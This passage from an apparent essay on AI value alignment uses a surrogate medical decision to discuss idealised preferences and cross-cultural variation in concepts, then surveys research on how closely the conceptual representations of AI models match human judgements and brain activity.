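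To be fully informed, the stroke patient might likewise have to live with severe disability and learn what it is like, which could change what she wants. Asking what she would want if fully informed therefore doesn't settle whether the daughter should follow her wishes from before or after that change. A patient with dementia has an actual later self as well as a hypothetical one. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, notes that we don't ordinarily consider what people used to care about when we decide what is in their interests, which makes it harder to explain why a patient's former values should count.

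Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that an all-knowing adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to *full* information, so they might not apply to a theory based on everything the person herself is capable of knowing. That seems right, and what the patient would want by that standard is closer to something a daughter could hope to estimate. But someone still has to decide how much the patient is capable of knowing, and whether that includes what she could learn only by changing.

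Railton anticipated some of this. He accepts that several options could be equally good for A and doesn't think that is a problem. He worries more that A+ might be too loosely specified to have definite wishes. He tentatively answers that we can often say how one new belief would change what someone wants, so we might reach A+ through a long series of such small changes. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he calls a big "if". He also notes that giving someone information, or just asking her to reflect, can change the preferences we hoped to measure. Philosophers also disagree about how to read his formula. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, distinguishes four interpretations and rejects three.

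The philosopher David Enoch raises a more basic objection, asking why informed wishes should have more authority than actual ones. We change the batteries in a watch because there is a correct time, and the watch might not show it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to improve the watch. Similarly, if things are good for a person because she desires them, there seems to be no independent truth that better-informed desires could track more accurately, and no reason to favour one way of improving her desires over another.

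Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing, much as cleaning her palate helps a taster find out which ice cream she likes best. We can see why a clean palate helps without knowing in advance which flavour is right. This is a good reason to imagine the patient with an accurate idea of life on a ventilator, and to rule out wishes based on a mistake about what the machine does, but it doesn't settle how much experience of that life she would need.

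### Norms for a role instead of one person's preferences

If preferences are often unsettled, engineers could align AI systems with something else. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) criticise the "preferentist" approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and rationality as maximising the satisfaction of preferences. They argue that a rational person need not have preferences that fit expected utility theory, and that the theory leaves open which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

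The proposal also changes how to interpret the data companies already collect. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), drawing on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, describes these as judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". A rater who marks one answer as better is judging whether it is a good answer of its type, and may have no personal stake in it. She might prefer a clear explanation of parrot care even if she dislikes parrots.

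In the hospital, a standard for the system's role could require it to give the daughter accurate information, avoid pressing her towards a decision, and say which of its statements about her mother are guesses. The system could do all of this without knowing what her mother would want. People also write such standards down, teach them to new staff and argue over them in public, so a system could learn about them from far more evidence than one patient's letters provide.

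But the system would need other human concepts instead. It would have to distinguish pressing someone from advising her strongly, and judge when accurate information is misleading. A standard for medical advisers would almost certainly also mention harm and consent. The people negotiating it might all agree that the system should "respect the patient's dignity" but mean different things by it, and they might not discover this until the system did something some of them found undignified. Substituted judgment, the standard for surrogates, creates a further problem because it is itself a norm for a role, and it tells the daughter to work out what her mother would have wanted. A hospital could replace it with another norm, but patients who expect their own wishes to count would have good reason to object.

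### Clear cases and unclear ones

None of these arguments shows that every question about the patient's wishes lacks an answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their pairs so that the two bets would be worth about the same. If they had offered a 99% chance of $4 against a 99% chance of $3, probably few students would have asked a higher price for the second. One commenter on *Against utilitarianism* argues that a good account of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, just as a good account of baldness shouldn't separate two men who differ by a few hairs. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some the other, the commenter thinks it reasonable to say that neither is better for her. But if every plausible version of the patient would refuse ten years on the ventilator, then she would refuse it, whatever one thinks about the operation.

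However, it can be hard to tell which cases are clear. Most students in the first experiment never described any of their preferences as "slight", yet changing the form of the question often reversed the order of those preferences. A patient who spoke firmly in favor of an operation might have spoken just as firmly against it under a different framing. Her confidence is therefore weaker evidence of what she wants than agreement between her answers to different questions on different occasions.

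A system also doesn't need a more precise concept than the people it serves. If someone asks for a rose from the garden, a gardener who cuts the stem an inch higher than expected has still brought a rose, because there is no exact point on the stem where the rose begins. People disagree measurably about what even common words mean, so demanding an exact boundary for "what she would want" would ask the system to do something the daughter can't do either. Relatives often guess wrong about what a patient would choose, even when she can be asked. This reply justifies tolerating some mismatches, but not all of them. Two concepts can be equally vague but about different cases, so a system that was unsure whether three clear refusals counted as a wish would not share the daughter's concept.

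When the answer is unsettled, the system can say so. It might tell the daughter that her mother would refuse ten years on the ventilator under every reasonable set of conditions, but that her mother's view of the operation depends on whether one imagines her as she was last spring or after a year of living with the disability. It could then ask which the daughter thinks should count. Armstrong and Mindermann note that staying close to agnostic is desirable in some settings, because a system with the wrong model of someone's wishes can make disastrous decisions with great confidence. Because the way a question is asked can affect the answer, the system should ask in more than one way and tell the daughter if her answers conflict.

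A system that reports a range of answers still needs a way to decide which ones to include. The theory that the patient secretly wanted the ventilator fits her behaviour perfectly, but if the system included every theory that fits, its report would be of no use to her daughter. To exclude that theory, the system needs roughly the human concept of a mistake, including which mistakes are common and which would be bizarre.

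## How much human concepts vary between people and cultures

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake or a wish, so an AI system can't match everyone. A fairer standard is the human baseline, which is how well one person matches another on the same task, or matches their own answers later. The stroke patient's daughter and sister don't have identical concepts of harm or dignity, but they have both looked after her and mostly understood each other. If people manage this despite measurable differences between their concepts, then differences of that size are tolerable in ordinary life, at least when people can notice and correct misunderstandings.

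### Cups, tomatoes and penguins

In 1973 the linguist William Labov asked people to name drawings of containers that varied in width and height. According to *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023), people put the boundary between cups and bowls in different places, and they disagreed more about unusual shapes than about typical ones. The boundary also moved with the context, since people were more likely to say "bowl" when they imagined food in the container.

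McCloskey and Glucksberg found the same pattern with words. For *Natural categories*, 30 students judged whether 540 items belonged to given categories, in each of two sessions. They changed their answers much less often for clear cases such as chairs than for borderline ones such as bookends. Hampton reanalysed the data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a student accepting an item rose with how typical people considered it, mostly along a single curve. He traced some of the exceptions to items that people didn't know well. So someone who knows how typical an item is can predict roughly how divided people will be about it.

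Hampton had earlier looked for gaps between members and non-members of everyday categories and found none. According to *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, his participants only just counted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges. They also narrowly excluded tomatoes from the vegetables, but the US Supreme Court had ruled in 1893 that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, reasoning that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words.

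Marti and colleagues tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist. They recruited 1,799 people in the US and gave half of them animals and the other half politicians. Each person had one target. Someone whose target was "finch", for example, saw all 36 pairs of the nine other animals and chose which animal in each pair, such as a whale and a penguin, was more like a finch. People saw each pair twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't guessing.

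The researchers then used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar answers. The model keeps the number of groups small, but it adds another when people's answers differ by more than their own inconsistency can explain. With about 100 people for each word, it found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The probability that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

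A sample of 100 will miss rare versions, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to catch. When the sample is large, the basic formula is roughly

estimated total = groups found + f₁² / (2 × f₂),

where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with exactly two. Suppose that 100 people form ten groups, four of which have one member and two of which have two. The estimate is then 10 + 16/4 = 14. With a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues estimated that some words have as many as 50 versions in the population.

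A second experiment used a different task and gave similar results. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as whether a finch is smart. The model found 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people who disagree in this way may differ in what they mean by "graceful" rather than in how they think of seals.

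These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because the groups differ mainly in what people associate with an animal, and much less in which animals they would call by its name. The participants weren't asked to pick out a penguin, and they would surely have agreed about which birds are penguins. Whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale depends on whether one thinks of feathers or of swimming. Such differences in association still matter, because Wynn and colleagues' learners used similarity judgements to decide how to treat unfamiliar actions. Marti and colleagues also report that two random people agreed on average only 50% of the time, and 33% for one concept. The 33% figure can't be an ordinary rate of agreement, because on a question with two possible answers, pairs from a large group will agree at least about half the time, however divided the group is.

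The participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They typically guessed about two-thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. Even people whose answer hardly anyone shared thought they were in the majority. This weakens the argument from everyday success, because people may get along partly because their concepts match and partly because they seldom discover the differences. The daughter and the patient's sister could use the word "dignity" with each other for thirty years and find out only at the bedside that they meant different things.

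### The same word in another language

Languages can differ in where they draw boundaries and still have a good deal in common. Some languages, for example, have a single word for the colours that English speakers call green and blue. The World Color Survey recorded how people in 110 non-industrialised societies name colours, according to *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, argue that a single principle explains much of the variation. A larger colour vocabulary lets people be more precise but is more complex. The best vocabulary is the one that minimises

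complexity − β × accuracy.

Complexity here is how much information a speaker's choice of word encodes about the colour she has in mind. Accuracy is how much a listener learns about the colour from the word, and β is the weight a language gives to accuracy. Each value of β has its own best vocabulary. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real languages come close to the best possible trade-off between complexity and accuracy, and that small changes in β account for much of the difference between languages. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* reproduced the result and found that languages cluster towards the simpler end of the range.

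On this account, a speaker with one word for green and blue and a speaker with two face the same problem but have settled for different amounts of precision. The explanation may not depend on human biology. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021), neural networks trained to play a colour game developed vocabularies similar to human ones. Colour is unusually easy to study, though, because researchers can put every colour on a chart and ask people to name it, whereas nobody has a chart of all the situations in which someone might or might not have consented.

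*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) covers a broader range of words, comparing 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. It assumes that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings, and measures this mainly with text from Wikipedia. In English, the close neighbours of "beautiful" include "colourful" (with a similarity of 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French translations of those words are less similar to *beau*, at 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. To score a pair of translations, Thompson and colleagues took the 100 nearest neighbours of one word and correlated their similarities to it with the corresponding similarities in the other language. They repeated this in the other direction and averaged the two results.

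For a baseline, Thompson and colleagues compared two different collections of English text. The same word scored only 0.53 on average, so a perfect score of 1 isn't a realistic target for a translation. Between languages, words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives scored from 0.49 to 0.84, about as high as the English baseline or higher. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "water" 0.28, while "move", "feather" and "branch" all scored below 0.15. Thompson and colleagues suggest that number and kinship words do well because they belong to tightly organised systems. A language that has words for "mother", "daughter" and "son" relates them by generation and sex, which limits how much their meanings can vary.

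A low score for one word means little, because the scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar 201 Dutch and English translations were, although this rose to 0.60 for averages over whole subject areas. Meanings matched better between languages whose speakers had similar cultures, even after Thompson and colleagues allowed for geographical distance and the languages' shared history. Culture, history and geography together explained about 36% of the variation. This counts against the idea that common words simply label categories that already exist in the world. It also means that a system that has to learn the differences could use what it knows about a culture to anticipate some of them.

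Researchers disagree about whether abstract words vary more than concrete ones. Thompson and colleagues found no relationship between how concrete a word is and how well it matches its translations. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) found a strong relationship in 35 languages. Words for things like food and the body matched better than words like "injustice" and "democracy". They attribute the different result to their method, which sampled about 10,000 words and compared each with all the others instead of only its nearest neighbours. If they are right, we should expect "consent" and "dignity" to vary more between languages than "ventilator".

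Lewis and colleagues also found that languages agree much more on how words relate within a subject than between subjects. Two languages may relate "earth" and "sun" in much the same way, while one places astronomy words closer to religious words than the other does. The pattern held in English essays by 38,500 people with different first languages. Writers with the same first language made similar associations in English, and the similarity was weaker but still detectable in high-scoring essays. If the stroke patient wrote her letters in a second language, her phrase "being a burden" could have associations for her that neither a fluent reader nor an AI system would suspect from the English.

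### Emotions and wanting

Emotion words are closer to preferences, and they show both variation and common structure. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) checked which emotions share a word across 2,474 languages. If many languages in a family use one word for both grief and regret, for instance, their speakers probably see the two as closely related. The patterns of shared words differed significantly between language families and were more similar in families that were geographically close. But every family separated emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they rouse the body.

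Shared words are a fairly coarse measure, because a dictionary can list two senses of a word without showing that people hardly ever use one of them. When Thompson and colleagues tried a measure of this kind on their own, mostly non-emotional vocabulary, it explained far less of the variation in people's ratings of Dutch and English translations than their context-based measure did. Jackson and colleagues' method could therefore miss differences in everyday use. Their evidence for the common structure is stronger because it covers so many languages. A system could use it to assume that a patient's word for an unfamiliar emotion describes something pleasant or unpleasant, and calm or agitated, but not much more.

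The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard hold that all languages can express a small set of basic meanings that nobody can define in simpler terms, and that WANT is one of them. If they are right, people everywhere have at least one of the concepts that the daughter needs, and a translator can always convey "she does not want this".

Wierzbicka and Goddard don't require every language to have a word that means only "want". The Spanish verb *querer*, for example, means both "want" and "love", and they would count "want" as one of its distinct meanings. Critics object that this makes their claim hard to refute. A linguist who expects to find WANT can split a broad word into two meanings, while one without that expectation might conclude that speakers have a single, broader concept. Thompson and colleagues say only that their results don't rule out universal basic meanings.

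Even if the claim is true, it settles less than the daughter might hope, because two people could agree completely on what "want" means and still imagine the patient under different conditions.

### Accidents and excuses in ten societies

Most people in industrialised countries care a great deal whether a harm was intentional, and psychologists widely assumed that people everywhere care in the same way. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. Each participant heard four short stories, in which someone hit a person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo.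 In some versions the character acted on purpose or had a motive, while in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the character deserved punishment, and what others would think of him.

Overall, intention or motive multiplied the odds of a rating one step harsher by about five. The factor was 20 for theft and only 1.5 for the food taboo. It also varied between societies. The figures from Barrett and colleagues' statistical model imply a factor of about three in a society one standard deviation below the average and about eight in a society one standard deviation above it. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It was not significant overall among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

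In a second set of stories, a character had a possible excuse for hitting someone. In all ten societies, people judged the act much less harshly if the character was defending himself, or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. A sincere belief that hitting weak people was good for them did not soften people's judgments in any of the societies. Insanity and honest mistakes were strong excuses in Los Angeles but carried no weight in Yasawa.

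In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that these ratings are comparable. He points out that notions such as "bad person" and "on purpose" may differ between societies. The Yasawans gave much the same mild rating to everything in the first set of stories, and he suspects they may have thought the proper way to answer was to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story also involved strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know each other and regard stealing from outsiders as more acceptable. In reply, Barrett accepted that some or even all of the variation could come from how people interpreted the stories.

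Sperber's point about the middle of the scale can't be the whole explanation, because the same Yasawans did distinguish self-defence from an unprovoked attack. Later work also found a difference that is harder to attribute to the scale. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes how McNamara and colleagues compared Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans. The Indigenous Fijians judged accidental harms more severely than the other two groups did, but their judgements also changed most when the experimenters prompted people to focus on thoughts.

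So they evidently could use information about intentions, but they gave it less weight by default. In the region that includes Yasawa, anthropologists have reported norms against speculating about other people's reasons. Such a norm would directly affect the daughter's task, because relatives might be reluctant to say what an unconscious woman would want, even if they had a good idea of the answer.

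### Who decides for the patient

Substituted judgment gives authority to the patient's own wishes, which isn't the custom everywhere. In much of East Asia, doctors have traditionally discussed a serious diagnosis with the family first, sometimes without telling the patient, and relatives have expected to decide together. Practice is changing, and families within any one country differ.

A family that decides together may still have the same concept of wanting as other families. A son may know exactly what his father wants and weigh it alongside what the family can bear and what a good son owes his father. He and the stroke patient's daughter could make identical predictions about what both parents want and still disagree about how to act on those predictions. An engineer who saw only their decisions might wrongly conclude that the son had misunderstood his father.

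The patient may also want the custom followed. Suppose the stroke patient had always said that her children should decide such things when the time came. A system that inferred her treatment preferences from her letters, and presented them to the daughter as her mother's wish, would have missed the one wish she had expressed clearly. The system also couldn't safely infer this wish from her background. Knowing where her parents were born would be a reason to ask the daughter how the family makes decisions, but it would be weak evidence about this particular woman, who might have moved abroad partly to get away from relatives who decided things for her.

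### What would count as too much variation

In most of these studies, people share a structure but differ over its boundaries or how much weight to give each part. They agree that chairs are furniture but waver over bookends. Their languages divide the same colours into more or fewer categories, and everyone excuses self-defence but people disagree about accidents. The pattern is weakest for word meaning in general, since even the meaning of "water" matches only moderately between languages. Nobody has tested the pattern on "what she would want" nearly as thoroughly as on colour.

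Widespread disagreement about the clearest cases would count strongly against a shared model, for example if many people saw no connection between a patient's three calm refusals of a treatment and whether she wanted it. So would variation without any order, where knowing how someone had sorted half the cases didn't help predict how she would sort the rest. If Marti and colleagues' experiments had shown such variation, the researchers would have kept finding new groups as they added people, until everyone had a group of their own. Instead, most of the variety appeared within the first 50 people, although the researchers caution that this is partly because they asked a limited number of questions.

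Even if a word has 50 versions, six well-chosen yes-or-no questions could in principle tell them apart, because six questions have 64 possible sets of answers. A real system would need more questions because people are inconsistent. To test this directly, researchers could give a system many people's judgements, let it ask a new person a few questions, and have it predict the rest of her answers. They would compare its accuracy with her own consistency, which averaged 88% among Marti and colleagues' participants. If its accuracy stayed far below that level however many other people it had learned from, other people's concepts would be of little use for learning hers.

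## How closely AI representations match human ones

Marti and colleagues studied how people think of finches by asking whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Researchers can ask an AI system the same kind of question and compare its answers with people's to measure representational alignment.

### Comparing minds by what they find similar

Researchers can compare a person's concepts with a language model's by looking at which concepts each treats as similar, without knowing how either stores them. They can't compare the stored concepts directly, because even two versions of the same model, trained from different random starting points, will encode "cat" as different lists of numbers. But both versions will probably place "cat" closer to "kitten" than to "truck", and so will a person.

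A common way to find the pattern is to show someone three things and ask which is the odd one out. A person who picks the fern from a dog, a lizard and a fern has in effect judged the dog and the lizard to be the most similar pair. From enough of these choices, researchers can estimate how similar every pair is and put these estimates in a table called a similarity matrix. They then check how well one system's matrix correlates with another's.

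Suppose a person and an AI system each rank the six pairs of dog, lizard, fern and sofa from most similar (1) to least similar (6). The person thinks mainly about which things are alive, while the system relies more on colour and texture.

| Pair | Person's rank | System's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and lizard | 1 | 3 |
| Lizard and fern | 2 | 1 |
| Dog and fern | 3 | 4 |
| Dog and sofa | 4 | 2 |
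| Fern and sofa | 5 | 5 |
| Lizard and sofa | 6 | 6 |

For n pairs, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/210, or about 0.71, which suggests a good match. But the person and the system would choose the same odd one out in only one of the four possible triplets (both would pick the sofa from lizard, fern and sofa). Random guessing would produce more agreement on average. So the same two sets of judgements can look similar or dissimilar, depending on the measure.

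A model's score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. The largest collection of odd-one-out choices contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, covering the 1,854 everyday objects in the THINGS database. Because people often disagreed, even a perfect model could be expected to match only about 67% of their choices, while guessing among the three objects would match 33%. A model that matches 62% has therefore covered about 85% of the distance from guessing to the best expected score.

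A system can even beat the human baseline by always giving the most common answer. Suppose 70% of people pick the fern from a triplet and 30% pick the dog. Two random people will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a system that always picks the fern will agree with a random person 70% of the time. If researchers count the majority's choice as the right answer, the system will score 100%. But it will always be wrong about the 30% who pick the dog, and the stroke patient might be one of them.

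### Everyday objects

Du and colleagues (2025) had two AI models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, make odd-one-out choices about the THINGS objects. They used these choices to work out 66 dimensions on which the objects seemed to vary for each model, and did the same for people. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern", and the models' similarities between objects closely matched people's. ChatGPT-3.5 is a language model, so it had learned about these objects largely from text.

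Vision models, which learn from photographs, have done worse in one respect. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, suspected that these models represent small differences well, such as those between breeds of dog, but miss broad relationships. A dog and a fish look very different, for example, but people group both as animals. To test this, the researchers collected new human choices on three kinds of triplets: those containing broadly different things, those containing things from a single category, and those testing where one category ends and another begins.

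| Kind of triplet | Models before extra training | Models after extra training | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, the weakest model did hardly better than guessing when comparing broadly different things, while several models matched or nearly matched people at category boundaries. A test that used only category boundaries would have missed the problem with broader comparisons. For example, one standard model represented photographs of lizards as similar to photographs of plants and fruit with a similar colour, texture or background.

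The extra training needed surprisingly little human data. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one model to imitate the THINGS choices, used it to make a huge number of similar choices about other photographs, and trained the remaining models on those. Afterwards these models placed lizards closer to other animals, and they beat the human baseline on choices among broadly different things. The researchers scored them against the majority's choice, so beating the baseline means that they matched average opinion better than one person matches another.

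The extra training also made the models better at identifying hard cases. People take longer over a triplet when they are unsure. Before the training, the models' uncertainty about broadly different things was barely correlated with how long people took (−0.01 to 0.18). Afterwards the correlations were about 0.5. An AI system needs something like this ability if it is to recognise borderline cases of "harm" and ask about them.

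The extra training also helped models in 32 of 40 tests of classifying new photographs after seeing one labelled example of each class. This fits Wynn and colleagues' finding that learners with more human-like similarity judgements did better on unfamiliar actions.

These results favour the view that machines can learn human concepts from people over the view that the world alone provides them. After training on enormous numbers of photographs, the models still didn't group animals as people do, but they learned to from human choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two much more general systems, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models had done before the extra training, but clearly worse than the vision models did after it. This weakens a reply Wentworth could make, that a model trained to name or match pictures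 isn't general enough for his hypothesis to apply.

### Which language models are most human-like

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) looked for the design choices that make a model's similarity judgments human-like. The researchers gave 77 openly available models about 35,000 questions each, of the form "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" The questions covered 128 of the THINGS objects. They used the answers to build a 30-dimensional map of each model's concepts. They rotated, shifted and rescaled each map to fit a map of human concepts as closely as possible, then measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

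Instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a good fit. The test may partly explain this, because a model without that training is more likely to misunderstand the question or answer carelessly, which would make its map poor even if its internal vectors were just as human-like. Studdiford and colleagues used answers rather than internal vectors so that people and models would take similar tests, and because nobody knows which part of each model to compare with human concepts.

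Larger models tended to have more human-like maps (the correlation with the number of adjustable values was 0.45), but size had no clear separate effect once the researchers controlled for other features, such as the length of the model's internal vectors. GPT-5.4 did worse than some open models that score much lower on standard tests of ability. FastText, an older and far simpler program that gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, did notably well. So more capable systems do not necessarily have more human-like concepts, at least for concrete things such as lions and banjos.

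The researchers repeated their analysis on 213 emotion words and again found that instruction tuning predicted a good fit. This is a useful check on which design choices matter, but it doesn't show whether models represent grief or shame as accurately as they represent objects. For objects, the fit was better for more concrete and typical items and worse for words with several meanings. We might therefore expect a worse fit for "harm" and "dignity", which are abstract and have several meanings, although the researchers didn't test this.

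### Categories and their typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared the internal vectors of more than 40 language models with data from the 1970s experiments on fuzzy categories. The data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The researchers first had a program sort each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. At each model's best layer, the clusters' agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best-known small model, BERT-large, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

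Agreement about typicality was much weaker. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a human-like model should place "robin" closer to "bird". For most models, the correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. Hampton had found that typicality also predicts how much people disagree about whether something belongs to a category. A system whose vectors don't reflect typicality would need another way to tell that bookends, unlike chairs, are a borderline case of furniture.

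These typicality correlations come from the vectors that models assign to words before taking context into account. A model might still answer correctly when asked which birds are typical. Shani and colleagues also couldn't test the strongest commercial systems, because their developers don't release the internal vectors. The result therefore shows only that typicality is hard to find in one part of certain models.

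Shani and colleagues also conclude that the models compress information more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. Their measure of efficiency gives better scores to clusters whose members are close together. The program that made the models' clusters was designed to group items that way, so the comparison favours the models. Human categories also have other uses, so a worse score doesn't mean that people organise information badly. A cook, for example, might group salt with knives because both are always on the counter.

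### Concepts that involve the body

People blind from birth can understand a good deal about colour. Language models lack all the senses. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) examines how much difference this makes by comparing human ratings of 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The ratings covered emotion, how easily people can picture what a word refers to, what it is like to sense it, and which parts of the body people use to act on it. Both models matched people well on features such as emotion, but less well on those related to the senses and movement.

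GPT-4 matched people more closely than GPT-3.5 did, and the paper links this to GPT-4's training on images. The improvement extended to touch, perhaps because someone who knows what a pineapple looks like can guess how it feels. But when Studdiford and colleagues compared many models, training on images made no difference when considered alone. After they controlled for other features, it was associated with slightly less human-like maps. Their set included few models trained on images, and they measured overall similarity between objects, which may depend little on how things feel. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differ in many ways besides training on images, so that training may not explain GPT-4's improvement.

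Training on text alone can produce considerable human-like structure. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes models that were trained only to predict words and then had to infer concepts from the text they were given. The concepts formed a structure that stayed much the same across contexts, predicted people's judgements and resembled patterns of brain activity.

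It is unclear how much the gap in bodily features matters for the stroke patient. Her wishes about the ventilator depend partly on what it is like to have a tube in the throat and be unable to turn over. Patients' accounts can give a model some of the relevant information, such as how many of them hated the tube. The model may be less reliable about discomforts that patients seldom mention because everyone with a body takes them for granted.

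### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that language models can correctly answer the questions people normally treat as proof of understanding a concept and still fail to apply it. They called this problem "Potemkin understanding" and found it to be pervasive. A correct explanation is therefore often a poor guide to whether a model can apply a concept. It is a better guide for people, who tend to get the explanation wrong when they don't understand the concept. An examiner will usually assume, reasonably, that a medical student who can explain informed consent correctly can also recognise it.

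Such a model might correctly say that consent requires understanding, then judge that a patient consented because she nodded at a doctor whose language she didn't speak. If sharing a concept means sorting cases the way people do, the model doesn't fully share this one, however good its definition. An engineer who only asked it what consent means would learn very little about how it applies the concept.

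People also misapply concepts they can define. A judge, for example, can define bias and still be biased. The problem is worse in a model because we have far less experience of which mistakes accompany which correct answers, so a test designed for medical students may miss the mistakes a model is likely to make. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may misapply concepts less often, but only tests that have them apply concepts to specific cases can show whether they do.

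### Comparisons with the brain

Some researchers compare models with human brain activity instead of human judgements. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 630 models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received human-written captions. Models that performed better tended to match the scans more closely. The correlation between performance and brain match was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. During training, a model's match with the scans tended to improve before its performance did.

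The correlation of 0.89 may be too high. Shen and colleagues used a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which tends to give higher scores to models with longer internal vectors even when there is no real similarity. More capable language models often have longer vectors, so some of the correlation could come from that. This objection applies less to the result about training, because the length of a model's vectors doesn't change while it learns. But that result still doesn't show that a model has to become brain-like to improve.

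Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used brain scans to try to separate concepts from words. The 17 participants thought about 180 concepts, each presented in sentences, pictures and clouds of related words. Some parts of the brain responded to a concept in much the same way in all three forms. Fifteen AI models predicted activity better in those parts than elsewhere, even where those parts respond only weakly to language. This suggests that the models' vectors carry information about concepts as well as the words for them.

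An AI model's match with the brain can be statistically reliable but small. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by He and colleagues in which people listened to stories while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The study compared how similar words were to one another in the recordings and in language models. The correlation was only about 0.09 for a model that took context into account, and 0.06 for FastText, which does not. Such recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model might score low. To interpret 0.09, we would need to know how well one listener's recordings match another's.

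### Whether AI systems are converging on one model of the world

If the world determines which concepts every capable learner forms, AI systems should grow more alike as they improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that this happens and called it the Platonic representation hypothesis. They gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The more capable a language model was, the more closely its pattern of similarities between captions matched the vision models' pattern of similarities between photographs. Huh and colleagues took this as a sign that both kinds of model are approaching a single statistical model of reality.

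Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models can seem more alike by chance. The first affects CKA, a measure that compares all the similarities in two systems at once. Its chance score rises as vectors get longer relative to the number of examples, and some of the vectors in this research had eight times as many numbers as there were photographs. The second comes from comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match. Models with 30 and 40 layers provide 1,200 comparisons, and the best match expected by chance rises with the number of comparisons.

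Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. Any similarity that remains must be due to chance. They repeated this many times to find a threshold that chance would exceed only 5% of the time, then rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

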